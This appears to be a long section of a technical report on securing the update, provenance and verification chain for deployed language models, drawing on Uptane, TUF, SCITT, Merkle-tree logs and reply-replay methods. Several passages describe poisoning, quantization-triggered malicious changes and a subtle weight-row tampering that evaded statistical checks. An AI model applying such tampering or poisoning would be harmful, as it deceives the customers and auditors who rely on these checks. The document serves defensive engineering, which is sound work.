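Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository holds the software for all the computers in a manufacturer's vehicles, and metadata that people sign with offline keys. The director repository uses online keys and an inventory of every vehicle to decide automatically what each vehicle should install. A vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both repositories list the same size and digest for it. An attacker who takes over the director can choose among genuine files but cannot add a malicious one.

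The manufacturer normally runs both repositories. For rental companies, the military and others that want control over their own fleets, Uptane describes an arrangement in which the fleet's owner runs the director. Applied to a model, it would work like this:

1. The supplier signs release 15 and publishes it. Nothing changes on the customer's servers.
2. The customer checks the signatures and tests the release on separate machines.
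3. The responsible official approves it for a stated use.
4. The customer's director signs an instruction that names the digests and the servers that should install them.
5. Each server compares this instruction with the supplier's metadata and installs the release only if they agree.
6. The server sends back a signed report of what it has installed, and the director checks the report against its inventory.

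The supplier can publish as often as it likes without changing what the customer runs, and the customer cannot accidentally install something the supplier never released. The signed report in the last step is weaker evidence, because an attacker who controls a server can use the server's key to sign and send a false report.

The director's online key is a poor substitute for an official's approval because an intruder could use it to order an untested release. Uptane allows more than two repositories, so a customer could add a third that contains only approvals, which officials sign with offline keys. The director could then distribute approved releases but not approve them.

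Uptane also describes a version in which the supplier's director, the customer's director and the image repository must all agree. This version withstands the takeover of either director, but gives the supplier a veto over every installation. In a dispute, the supplier could block an urgent fix that the customer had already tested.

### What carries over to models

Some model publishers, such as NVIDIA, already sign individual releases. The design described here for the rest of the update chain is a proposal borrowed from other software. TUF's specification covers software updates in general, and Uptane's standard covers ground vehicles, with other possible uses including drones and medical devices. Neither describes a deployment for generative models. There is no obvious technical obstacle to using them for models, since TUF works the same way whatever the files contain, and an Uptane image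 can consist entirely of data, such as a map.

Size is the most visible difference. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit a second. Uptane supports delta updates, which contain only the differences from the installed version. The publisher can prepare likely deltas in advance and sign them with offline keys, or the director can compute them on demand for each device. Deltas may save little after a full retraining, because it can change almost every weight. They would help more when a release changes a few files in a large folder. The server should compute the digest of the finished file as well as the delta, because a correct delta applied to the wrong starting version produces an untested model.

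An adapter is already a kind of partial update. A 200-megabyte adapter takes under two seconds to transfer over the same connection, but its metadata has to include the digest of the base model it requires.

The parts of a generative system also change at very different speeds. TUF's targets role can delegate, which means that it can authorize another set of keys to sign only certain files. Samuel and colleagues tried this on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, in a prototype with a separate delegated role for each of more than 8,000 libraries. The metadata that listed all these roles took up about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes when compressed. A model deployment with a few dozen parts would need far less. It might divide the work like this:

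| Part | How often it might change | Who could sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every few months | The supplier, with offline threshold keys |
| Adapter | Every few weeks | The team that trained it |
| System prompt and filters | Every few days | Two people from the team that runs the service |
| Retrieval index | Daily or hourly | An automated process, with a key that can sign nothing else |

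Dataplicity, a company that manages software on connected devices, keeps operating systems and applications on separate version lines, which lets a device maker update the application often without disturbing the operating system.

Separate lines create a testing problem, though, because three versions of the weights, four adapters, ten prompts and five indexes make 600 possible combinations, and nobody will test them all. The customer's approval should therefore name a complete set of digests. Editing the prompt creates a new set that needs its own approval, even if the approval takes five minutes. If an index changes every hour, an official can't approve each version, so the approval might instead name the process allowed to build it, the embedding model and the permitted sources.

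Su and colleagues' experiment with a hidden instruction is a good reason to keep system prompts in the image repository, signed with offline keys. Uptane advises this for the settings of security-critical computers. It also lets a director send settings directly to a vehicle, which is flexible but allows anyone who takes over the director to change them. A customer that writes its own prompts would need to run a small image repository for them.

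### Releasing in stages

Uptane advises manufacturers to try an update on reserved vehicles before sending it to everyone. A company with a hundred model servers could similarly instruct its director to install release 15 on one server, then ten, then the rest. During the rollout, two releases are in service, so both need approval, and the company needs a record of which server ran which release and when.

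Some monitoring of ordinary software can be automatic. SWUpdate, an open-source updater for embedded devices, lets the startup program count failed attempts to start a new version and return to the old one after too many. A worse language model will usually still start and answer fluently, so counting failed starts would catch only the crudest failures.

Rare failures are also hard to find in a small trial. If a new release gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, a trial with 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of producing one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests, and someone still has to recognize the answer as dangerous.

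Dataplicity advises letting software pause a release automatically but having a person decide whether to resume it. The error rate can fall on its own before anyone knows what the problem was or which devices it affected. The advice suits models well, since complaints about a model can fall simply because users have stopped relying on it.

### Going back on purpose

Sometimes a new release is worse than the one it replaces. Release 15 might fix the leak of confidential records but misread drug doses, and the company might want release 14 back while the supplier works on the problem. The update system has to allow this without letting an attacker force a rollback.

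Under TUF, the publisher can sign new targets metadata, version 33, that lists the files of release 14 again. The metadata version number still increases, even though the model is older. An attacker cannot do this without the targets keys.

Uptane adds a release counter to each image, and a vehicle rejects an image whose counter is lower than that of the one it replaces. This prevents someone who has taken over the director from choosing an old release with a known flaw. Uptane recommends raising the counter only when going back would be dangerous. Release 15 fixed a security flaw, so it should have counter 8, while release 14 has counter 7. To let the customer return to release 14, someone with the offline keys for the image repository must sign new metadata that gives it counter 8 as well. If release 15 had only improved the model's style, both releases could have had counter 7, and the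 customer's director could have switched between them freely.

The supplier holds those keys, so the customer cannot roll back past a security fix without the supplier's help. To do so alone, the customer would have to run an image repository for its own copies. Either way, rolling back reopens the old flaw, so the approval should specify a compensating measure (perhaps a filter on the dangerous phrase) and when the rollback will end.

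The old model may also no longer work with the current data. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says engineers must prepare for a safe rollback before a release, because going back can cause errors even when both versions work properly. If release 15 came with a new embedding model and the company rebuilt its index, release 14 needs the old index. The company must have kept that index, and it will lack the latest documents.

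The quickest way to return to an earlier version is to leave the old system running, unused, beside the new one. Microsoft calls this a blue-green model in its deployment guidance and considers switching traffic back more practical than reinstalling the earlier version. This is expensive for large models. Keeping the previous release of a model as large as Kimi K2 ready could take another 16 high-end processors.

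### Withdrawing a release

When an intruder at Red Hat got malicious packages signed in 2008, the company had no secure way to tell customers' machines to stop trusting them. Samuel and colleagues recommend combining two methods. Explicit revocation is a new signed statement that removes a key or file from the trusted list. It works as soon as a client receives it, but an attacker may block it. Implicit revocation is the expiry of the old statement, which takes longer but needs no message.

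If the customer runs the director, its servers can miss new root metadata even when no attacker blocks it. Uptane notes that a vehicle checks the image repository for new root metadata only when the director has an update for it. If a supplier's key were stolen and replaced during a month without updates, the customer's servers would not receive notice of the replacement. Uptane's remedy is to trigger the check with a dummy update that changes only a version number.

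To withdraw a release, the supplier signs new targets metadata that omits it, and clients will then refuse to download it. However, some servers may still need an old release to update to a newer one. If servers on release 13 can only reach release 15 through release 14, the supplier has to offer another route, such as a complete copy of release 15, before removing release 14.

Removing a release from the list does not affect servers that already run it, because TUF controls only what clients fetch. The customer can address this by having each server check the current approvals whenever it loads a model and at regular intervals afterwards. The customer must also decide in advance what happens if the running release loses its approval and no other is ready. Shutting down a model that summarizes meetings is easy, but a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency calls needs a manual procedure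 to fall back on.

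## Ledgers of provenance, tests and approvals

A server that checks approvals before it loads a model needs a record to check them against. TUF metadata provides part of that record by listing the current files, but it doesn't include the reasons for accepting them, and clients normally keep only the latest metadata. If release 15 misreads a drug dose, investigators will want to know who tested it, in which configuration, and whether anyone approved it for reading doses. An assurance ledger holds that information for every release, including those no longer in use.

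### What goes into an entry

Several existing formats could carry parts of a ledger entry. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes the main ones for ordinary software. An in-toto statement contains a signed claim about a step in producing software. SLSA provenance records who built a file, with what settings and from what inputs. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable inventory of the models, data and software in a system.

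Two other formats deal with models directly. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), adapts the signed manifests that photographers and news organizations use to show where a picture came from. A model's manifest lists the datasets and earlier models used to make the model as "ingredients". Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights, quantized copies and deployment to individual replies. Each record includes the digest of the one before.

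Sharif's format is still a proposal. Sharif submitted it as an individual draft, dated 31 March 2026, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts lapse after six months unless updated or replaced, and this one was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

Suppose a hospital approves release 15 for summarizing patients' letters. Its entry might look like this:

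| Field | The hospital's entry for release 15 | Format that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved configuration | Digests of the weights, adapter, prompt, chat template, filters, index, software and settings | in-toto statement, with a CycloneDX or SPDX inventory |
| Training data | One digest for the supplier's whole training set | C2PA manifest or Sharif's training record |
| Retrieval data | One digest for the hospital's indexed documents | C2PA manifest |
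| Build record | The supplier's code, base model, settings and build system | SLSA provenance |
| Test reports | The digest of each report, who ran the test, and the configuration tested | in-toto statement |
| Approver | The signature of the responsible medical officer | in-toto statement with a claim that the hospital defines |
| Permitted use | Summaries for staff who also have the letter; no drug doses | The hospital's own claim |
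| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | The hospital's own claim |
| Entry replaced | The digest of the approval for release 14 | The hospital's own claim |

The approver, permitted use, expiry date and replaced entry reflect the hospital's own decisions, which build and inventory formats don't cover. The closest model is Koch's gate receipt, which ties a decision to an exact artifact, policy and level of risk. It also lists the evidence that reviewers accepted, rejected or found out of date, and refers to approvals with a stated scope and end date. Koch designed it for software, firmware and circuit boards, so a hospital would have to adapt it.

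The software row can cover thousands of packages. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a reference stack of 48 open-source projects used in AI systems and found that it depended on 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. The entry can hold the digest of an inventory file while the file itself stays in ordinary storage. The inventory also needs a signature because, as C2PA notes, SPDX files are unsigned as of version 2.3 of that standard.

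An inventory can also be wrong even if no one has attacked it. Koch describes a Google Cloud tool called k8s-aibom, which generates inventories of running AI systems and marks each item as declared, inferred or unresolved. The ledger should keep those labels, because a declared version number is an unverified claim.

### Data commitments

A *data commitment* is a digest that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. In Sharif's design, the trainer computes a digest of every document, combines them into one, and signs it. The trainer can later prove that a particular document was in the set while keeping most of the others private.

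LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion items used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and many later models, shows why this would be useful. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the image generators derived from the dataset. If makers had recorded the dataset's digest in a public ledger, anyone could have searched for the digest to find their generators, but the search would have missed generators whose makers left the dataset out of their records.

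The owner of a site can change its contents without notice, so a web address alone does not commit to a dataset's contents. C2PA manifests therefore pair the address with a digest of the dataset. C2PA also warns that attackers can poison a model by changing how its trainers divide the data or the order in which the model sees it. A commitment can also cover the order if the trainer computes the combined digest over the documents in the order used, because reordering them changes the digest.

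Commitments can leak private information when documents are short and predictable. If a record reads "Patient 4417: type 2 diabetes", an outsider who obtains its digest, perhaps from a proof about the neighboring document, can hash versions of the record with different likely diagnoses until one matches. Sharif's design has this weakness because it hashes the plain document. The trainer can fix it by adding a secret random value to each document before hashing it.

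When a retrieval index changes every hour, the hospital can register a new commitment after each change. If it also keeps copies of the index, investigators can later establish which documents the model could have consulted at a given time.

### Build records for models

A model's build record has to show its ancestry. C2PA lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as the ingredients of a fine-tuned model or an adapter. For a model with many releases, C2PA suggests giving each intermediate checkpoint its own record that names the previous checkpoint and the dataset. People could then trace two competing versions back to the checkpoint they share.

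Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent the ancestry of AI models, because that ancestry has several parents at each step, includes steps that can't be repeated exactly, and crosses organizations. The objection about parents seems overstated, since SLSA provenance can list several inputs. The other two objections are more serious. A fine-tuning company can sign an accurate record of its own work, but for the base model it can only copy what that model's maker chose to disclose. And if repeating the training gives different weights, a customer can't use the record to check the result.

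Sharif's quantization record ties a quantized copy to the original by digest and lists the largest and average rounding errors in each layer, so that a verifier can reject a copy with unusually high errors. This could catch tampering with the weights during quantization. It probably wouldn't catch an attacker who designs the original so that ordinary rounding produces harmful behavior, because the errors would look normal. Sharif cites 2025 research in which malicious changes that took effect in quantized models succeeded 88.7% of the time and passed standard security checks.

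### The Merkle tree behind the log

Readers of an append-only log need an efficient way to check that an entry is present and that nobody has altered earlier entries. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling use a Merkle tree for both checks in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Their protocol logs the certificates that identify websites, but they note that the mechanism could log any kind of data.

For a log with seven entries, the tree looks like this:

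```
               root
             /      \
           P          Q
         /   \      /   \
        A     B    C     7
       / \   / \  / \
      1   2 3   4 5   6
```

Each number stands for the digest of one entry, and each letter for the digest of the two values beneath it, so A is the digest of 1 and 2, and P is the digest of A and B. The log's operator signs the root. Changing any entry changes every value above it, including the root. Before hashing, the method puts one marker byte in front of entries and a different one in front of pairs, which stops anyone from passing off a pair of digests as an entry.

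An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 4, the proof consists of 3, A and Q. The reader computes the digest of entry 4, combines it with 3 to get B, combines A with B to get P, and combines P with Q to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, entry 4 is in the log. The reader does not need to see the other six entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. When the log had six entries, its root was the digest of P and C. To prove that it has only added entry 7, the operator supplies P, C and 7. The reader combines P and C and checks the result against the old root, then combines C with 7 to get Q, combines P with Q, and checks that result against the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, P would have changed, and no single value of P could feasibly produce both roots.

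These proofs stay small as the log grows, because each level of the tree halves the number of branches. A log with 2²⁰ entries, about a million, has 20 levels, so an inclusion proof needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds only 32 bytes. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof for the same log needs at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes. A hospital that registered its index every hour would take about 120 years to fill such a log.

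An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is still in force. If a hospital withdraws its approval for release 14, for example, the approval stays in the log and its proof still verifies, so a server must also read the newer entries or fetch a fresh list of current approvals.

### Two versions of one log

Suppose a contractor runs the hospital's log and keeps two versions of it. The contractor gives the hospital's servers a version with an approval that includes drug doses, and gives a safety inspector a version with an approval that excludes them. Each version has its own signed root, and every proof within it is correct. This is called a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can mislead readers this way. They conclude that people have to treat each log as a trusted third party and leave the remedy to other work.

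The hospital and the inspector could discover the deception by comparing roots, but they may never think to do so. If the contractor has signed two different roots for a log of the same size, the two signatures prove misconduct. An outside *witness* makes the comparison routine. It stores the last root it signed, asks for a consistency proof with each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. The hospital's servers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Witnesses handle only digests, so a regulator or even a rival hospital could act as one without reading any entries.

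The protection depends heavily on how many signatures are required. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, two conflicting roots need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses must sign both. If the servers required only two signatures, the contractor could show each version to a different pair of witnesses without any witness breaking the rules. In general, with *n* witnesses and *t* required signatures, at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must sign both roots. The scheme gives no protection if the contractor's own staff run all five witnesses.

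In a blockchain, many parties must agree on each entry before it takes effect. This helps if several organizations all need to write to the log, none of them trusts another to run it, and conflicting entries would cause harm before anyone could resolve them. Five ministries that share one system and can each withdraw its approval might be in that position. A single hospital has an obvious operator for its log, and witnesses give it most of the same protection with a much simpler system. A blockchain is no better than an ordinary log at keeping out false test reports.

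### SCITT

In June 2026 the IETF published a general design for such logs as a Proposed Standard, IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Its usual name is SCITT, for supply chain integrity, transparency and trust. A test report would pass through it like this:

1. A testing laboratory, called the issuer, signs a statement about release 15. The statement identifies both the laboratory and the release.
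2. A transparency service, which runs the log, checks the signature and applies its registration policy. The policy might accept test reports only from laboratories on a list.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. The hospital's server checks the statement and the receipt. It can do this without contacting the service, which also suits disconnected sites.

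An issuer can keep the report's contents from the service by encrypting the report or, if it is too large or sensitive to send, registering only its digest. The same statement can go into several logs. Different issuers can also register conflicting statements about the same release, in which case the hospital decides whom to believe.

With this design, a ledger entry can consist of several documents. The supplier can sign the build record, the laboratory the test report, and the medical officer an approval that lists the digests of both. In a draft of *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) name test results, release approvals and deployment records among the statements that people might register. SCITT doesn't specify the content of those statements, so the hospital and its suppliers would still have to agree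 on how to write down a permitted use.

The operator can change the registration policy at any time, but must register every version of it in the log. Auditors can then repeat the checks under the rules that applied when each statement came in. If an operator quietly added an unqualified laboratory to the list for one afternoon, auditors could find the change in the log.

Issuers can still mislead readers. Statements don't have to reach the log in the order they were signed, so a report dated January may arrive in March. For reports that the hospital needs before approving a release, the registration time is safer evidence than the date on the report. An issuer can also run ten tests and register only the best result. The IETF advises readers to reject statements without receipts, which keeps them from relying on unregistered reports but doesn't reveal the other nine results. The hospital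 could require laboratories to register each test plan before they begin, so that readers would notice a missing result.

The rules for a stolen log key are also hard to reconcile with an append-only record, because the standard lets a service roll the log back to a point before the theft, adopt a new key and issue new receipts. Honest witnesses would refuse to sign the shortened log until someone explained why it was shortened, which seems right.

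Anyone adopting SCITT now would be early. A companion specification for how programs communicate with a transparency service was still with the editors in August 2026, according to the IETF working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*.

### What Atlas recorded, and at what cost

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a working prototype of this kind of record for models. The prototype was used during the fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model, and the BGE reranker, which sorts search results.

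Atlas runs a small recording program beside the training software. The program computes digests of every dataset and model that goes in or comes out, and records changes to the weights and settings. It also collects a hardware attestation from the protected Intel environment where training runs. It puts all of this in a timestamped C2PA manifest, signs the manifest, and sends it to a log built on Rekor, the software behind Sigstore's public log. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to its original data.

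Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas in every test, mostly because of producing manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and running checks in parallel and reusing results for unchanged parts cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary. An 8% overhead would add about two and a half days to a month-long training run, but the tests don't show that it would stay that low for a large generative model trained on thousands of processors.

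The prototype's verification service is part of the same program that records the evidence, so the tests did not include an independent check. Support for attesting GPUs was limited, although GPUs do most of the computation in training large models. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the log's operator is honest. They suggest that a distributed ledger could hold the signatures and proofs, with large files in ordinary storage, but they did not build one.

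Atlas records training runs, which are infrequent, but logging individual actions also seems practical. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs and logs each request from a language model to use an outside tool. Checking a request took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. The system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed or forbidden requests, so up to 1.3% may have got through.

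Sharif proposes signing every reply, together with digests of the request and the weights. A supplier that did this could not easily deny later that its service had given a particular answer. But a customer of a hosted service would still have to rely on the supplier's statement about which weights produced the answer.

### False statements with valid signatures

Critics can object that these ledgers only move trust from the model to the people who sign statements about it. If a supplier signs a false account of its training data, or a laboratory signs the results of a careless test, the proofs in the log will still be valid.

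The objection is stronger for models than for most software. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts that people can read, such as prompts and training scripts, from trained ones such as weights. An engineer can check a statement about a prompt by reading the file, but can't check weights this way, so the supplier's signature may be the only evidence for the build record.

Even an honest supplier can sign a poisoned model. Sharif cites 2025 experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. Sharif says this holds for models of any size, but experiments on particular models can't establish that. An example record in Sharif's draft lists 15 million training documents, so 250 would be one in 60,000. An auditor who read 1,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Raising the chance to 95% would require reading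 about 180,000 documents, and the auditor would still have to recognize the poison.

If the documents arrive before the trainer computes the commitment, the commitment covers them like any others. The example record also has a field for the results of a poison check, which reads "0". With a poor screening method, that number could be truthful and signed without showing whether the data is poisoned.

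Koch offers a partial answer, which is to limit what each signer can establish. Someone other than the signer writes a profile of the properties for which each source counts as evidence. In Koch's notation, for an item of evidence *e*:

TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

Evidence counts toward a property only if it includes a claim about that property and its source's profile allows that claim. In the strictest version, the system rejects an entire item of evidence if any of its claims exceed the profile. A decision needs trusted evidence for every required property, and a single failed result blocks it however many tests passed. In the hospital's case, the laboratory could establish that release 15 summarizes letters accurately, but only the medical officer could establish that the hospital accepts the risk. An inventory could show which parts were present but not that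 they work.

Koch also grades how independent a check is, from a system reviewing its own work to review by a separate organization. A second call to an AI model does not count as independent merely because it uses a different model or prompt. The hospital could accept the supplier's own measurements of speed but require an outside laboratory to test medical accuracy.

These rules prevent signers from making claims outside their authority, but not from lying about matters within it. Koch says that compromised providers can still cause false decisions, and excludes fraud by authorized people from the design's scope. Tests of the design so far show that software can apply the rules to prepared cases, but not that this reduces failures in practice.

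A ledger can record who said what about which files and make later changes visible, but it can't prove that a claim is true. According to the IETF, registering a statement under SCITT proves only that the issuer made it. After an accident, the laboratory can't replace its report with a more cautious one unnoticed, nor can the hospital narrow the permitted use to exclude whatever went wrong. This works only if they registered their statements before the accident and the witnesses were independent.

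A provenance ledger also makes poisoning easier to deal with once somebody finds it. If researchers identified a poisoned document two years after training, an inclusion proof would show that it was in the training set for release 15, and the build records would show which other models used the same data. Showing that a model wasn't trained on the document is harder, because a basic Merkle tree can't efficiently prove that something is absent. The supplier would have to let an auditor search the full list of digests, and the search would still miss a copy that differed by one character, because its digest would be different.

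Accountability depends on somebody imposing consequences and on signers being unable to disown their statements. The IETF leaves consequences outside its standard. A laboratory that regrets a report may claim that someone stole its key and signed it. The log can't show whether this is true, but it records when the report was registered. A report registered eight months before the laboratory first mentioned a theft is much harder to disown than one registered the night before.

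## Recomputing artifacts and outputs

An outsider can test some of the claims in a ledger by *re-derivation*, which means computing an artifact again from its declared inputs and checking that the result is identical, byte for byte. A customer who re-derives a file no longer has to trust the signer's account of the step that produced it.

In ordinary software, two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different programs, because the build tools write in details such as the time or a folder name. Engineers who work on *reproducible builds* either remove these details or record the build environment so that others can recreate it. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, this work took about a decade, and over 96% of packages in one release of the Linux distribution Debian now come out identical when the project builds them twice under deliberately varied conditions.

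### Why retraining gives different weights

Training adjusts a model's weights repeatedly, and the rounding differences that make replies vary also affect each adjustment. Two runs can therefore differ in the last digit of a weight after the first adjustment. The second adjustment then starts from different weights, and the runs diverge further. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that converting a model to another file format typically gives the same output every time, but that training and fine-tuning do not.

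Even if training were repeatable, a customer would need the supplier's data and code and a similar amount of computing power to repeat it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The prover shows that the committed weights produce a stated objective value (the score that training tries to improve) on public text, and the auditor can check this without repeating the computation. The proof is evidence of how well the weights perform on that text, but it provides little evidence of how they were trained.

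Re-derivation is more promising for steps after training, such as quantization, which are short and start from weights that already exist.

### What publishers of quantized models disclose

People who run models on their own machines often use quantized copies, which the original developer's signature does not cover. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai measured how many of these copies an outsider could re-derive. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 that used GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, and dropped two that contained no weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers.

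Their protocol requires a publisher to disclose four things:

- the source weights, usually at 16-bit precision;
- the version of the quantizing program;
- the calibration file, if there was one, which records how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text;
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantizing program.

None of the 198 repositories disclosed all four items. An outsider could obtain the weights and any calibration file for 148 of them, but none recorded the build environment, and GGUF has no field for it. Only 19 of the descriptive pages named the release of llama.cpp, the quantizing program, and none gave the compiler or the processor type.

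The result of 0 out of 198 therefore measures disclosure, not whether the files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tested reproducibility separately on four repositories from a publisher that discloses more than most. Each repository offered a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a Qwen model, for a total of eight target files. Using only the published descriptions, they matched one of the eight. They then supplied two missing settings. The first was the recipe, which gives the precision of each part of the model. The label alone doesn't specify this, since a file labeled "Q4_K_M" can keep some parts at more than 4 bits. The second was whether the quantizing program used floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that affects rounding.

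With both settings, 7 of the 8 files matched exactly on x86 processors, which most servers use, and 5 of 8 matched on arm64, which Apple's computers use. Two of the three failures on arm64 were trivial because the files differed only in how they encoded blocks of zeros. The remaining file failed on both. Its publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on the instructions that the builder's processor supports, and Liu and Tsai never found the right combination. They compared only the weights because the descriptive data at the start of a file can include a folder path from the publisher's computer.

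An outsider could reproduce at least three of the 198 files by guessing the build environment. Nobody has measured how many of the rest can be reproduced, and one unusually open publisher is weak evidence about the other 60 publishers.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and sample text. None of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, although they typically differed by only about 0.005%. When they quantized the model again with the recomputed file, 141 of the model's 335 parts came out different. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and list its digest with the other inputs.

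### One rounding or two

Floating-point contraction lets a processor calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and round once, instead of rounding the product and then the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the computer rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0, but if it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001.

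Differences this small can change the output because the program divides the weights into small blocks and looks for the scale that reproduces each block with the least error. When two scales are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program picks, and this can change the codes it stores for the whole block. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the usual builds for x86 and arm64 produced different files in three of four quantized formats. After they turned contraction off, all four matched.

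Turning it off raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%, from 10.744 to 10.750. The difference of 0.006 was about as large as its standard error of 0.005, so it could be due to chance. The test covered one model with 1.5 billion weights, in one format. A proposal to make the setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

If publishers adopted it, one volunteer could re-derive a popular file and post the signed result to an append-only log, so that others could rely on it without repeating the work. A single honest volunteer could expose a false file. But re-derivation can't expose a poisoned original, because a faithful quantization of a malicious model reproduces perfectly.

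### Why "almost the same" is not enough

Verifiers who can't get an exact match might accept a file that is close enough. Liu and Tsai tested this idea on a model with 1.5 billion weights. A harmless change of build environment altered 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Tampering with a 4-bit weight moves it by at least one step, typically about 0.27 standard deviations, or 20 times as far. Counting the weights that moved more than 0.1 standard deviations should therefore separate tampering from rounding.

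The count detected careless tampering. But a verifier who doesn't know the publisher's environment has to allow for the variation among all plausible environments. After allowing for the variation across five pairs of environments, the test could miss changes to just under 0.2% of the 4-bit weights, or about 2 million.

A careful attacker needs far fewer. In this model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own row of weights, which helps determine how likely the model is to choose that token next. Liu and Tsai changed one row in steps that were each too small to count. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics detected the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison would have detected the change each time.

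### Random spot checks

Re-deriving a whole file takes time, so a verifier may prefer to check a random sample of its blocks. If an attacker has altered 1% of the blocks, each random check misses the alteration with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, almost regardless of the file's size.

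The number of checks depends heavily on the share of altered blocks, however:

| Share of blocks altered | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. Liu and Tsai calculate that the verifier needs about 810,000 checks if an attacker alters only 100 blocks, and would have to check 95% of the file if the attacker alters only one. Changing one token's row affects very few blocks, so a spot check would almost certainly miss it. The verifier also needs authentic source weights for every block it checks. If the developer published only one digest for the whole source file, the verifier must download all of it (about 14 gigabytes) and might as well repeat the full quantization.

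A verifier can also spot-check a retrieval index by encoding random documents again. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that the new encodings often don't exactly match the originals here either. With PyTorch, a common software library, the coordinates of a document's encoding changed by about one part in ten million when the number of documents processed together in a batch changed. One 8-bit method changed them by up to 0.03, depending on which other documents were in the batch. For compressed indexes, the proposed remedy is to compress the recomputed encoding too and compare the short codes, which removes most of the small differences. A code can still change when a value lies near a boundary, so the verifier needs to allow a small margin there. The verifier also needs the documents, the embedding model and the table of codes.

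### Replaying replies

The arithmetic also applies to a model's replies. If a supplier uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 replies has about a 95% chance of including at least one from the cheaper model. Detection requires that the supplier can't predict which replies the verifier will check, and that the verifier can reliably tell whether a reply came from the model the supplier claims to use.

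Replaying a reply is difficult because the software normally chooses each token partly at random. It generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can generate the same random numbers. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, relies on this. Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.5, and the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 1.1 to the second. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model should write "no". If the supplier's reply has "yes" at that point, the verifier records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can cause occasional small gaps, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

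The shared seed is the only change the method requires to the supplier's software. The verifier can process a finished reply all at once, which is often 3 to 5 times as efficient as generating it. In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit copy from the advertised 16-bit model with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

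Differences in hardware made some changes harder to detect. For the largest model, the standard test could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 at a 1% false alarm rate when the honest runs came from a mix of A100 and H200 processors. The test could detect this change when both sides used the same setup.

Other methods compare the model's internal values. In TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, the supplier sends the largest values from the model's last layer, packed into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the values and checks that they are close. In Activation-DiFR, the supplier sends a compressed summary of these values, and 2 tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy. When the supplier used an A100 and the verifier used an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit memory change, compared with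 32 for TOPLOC.

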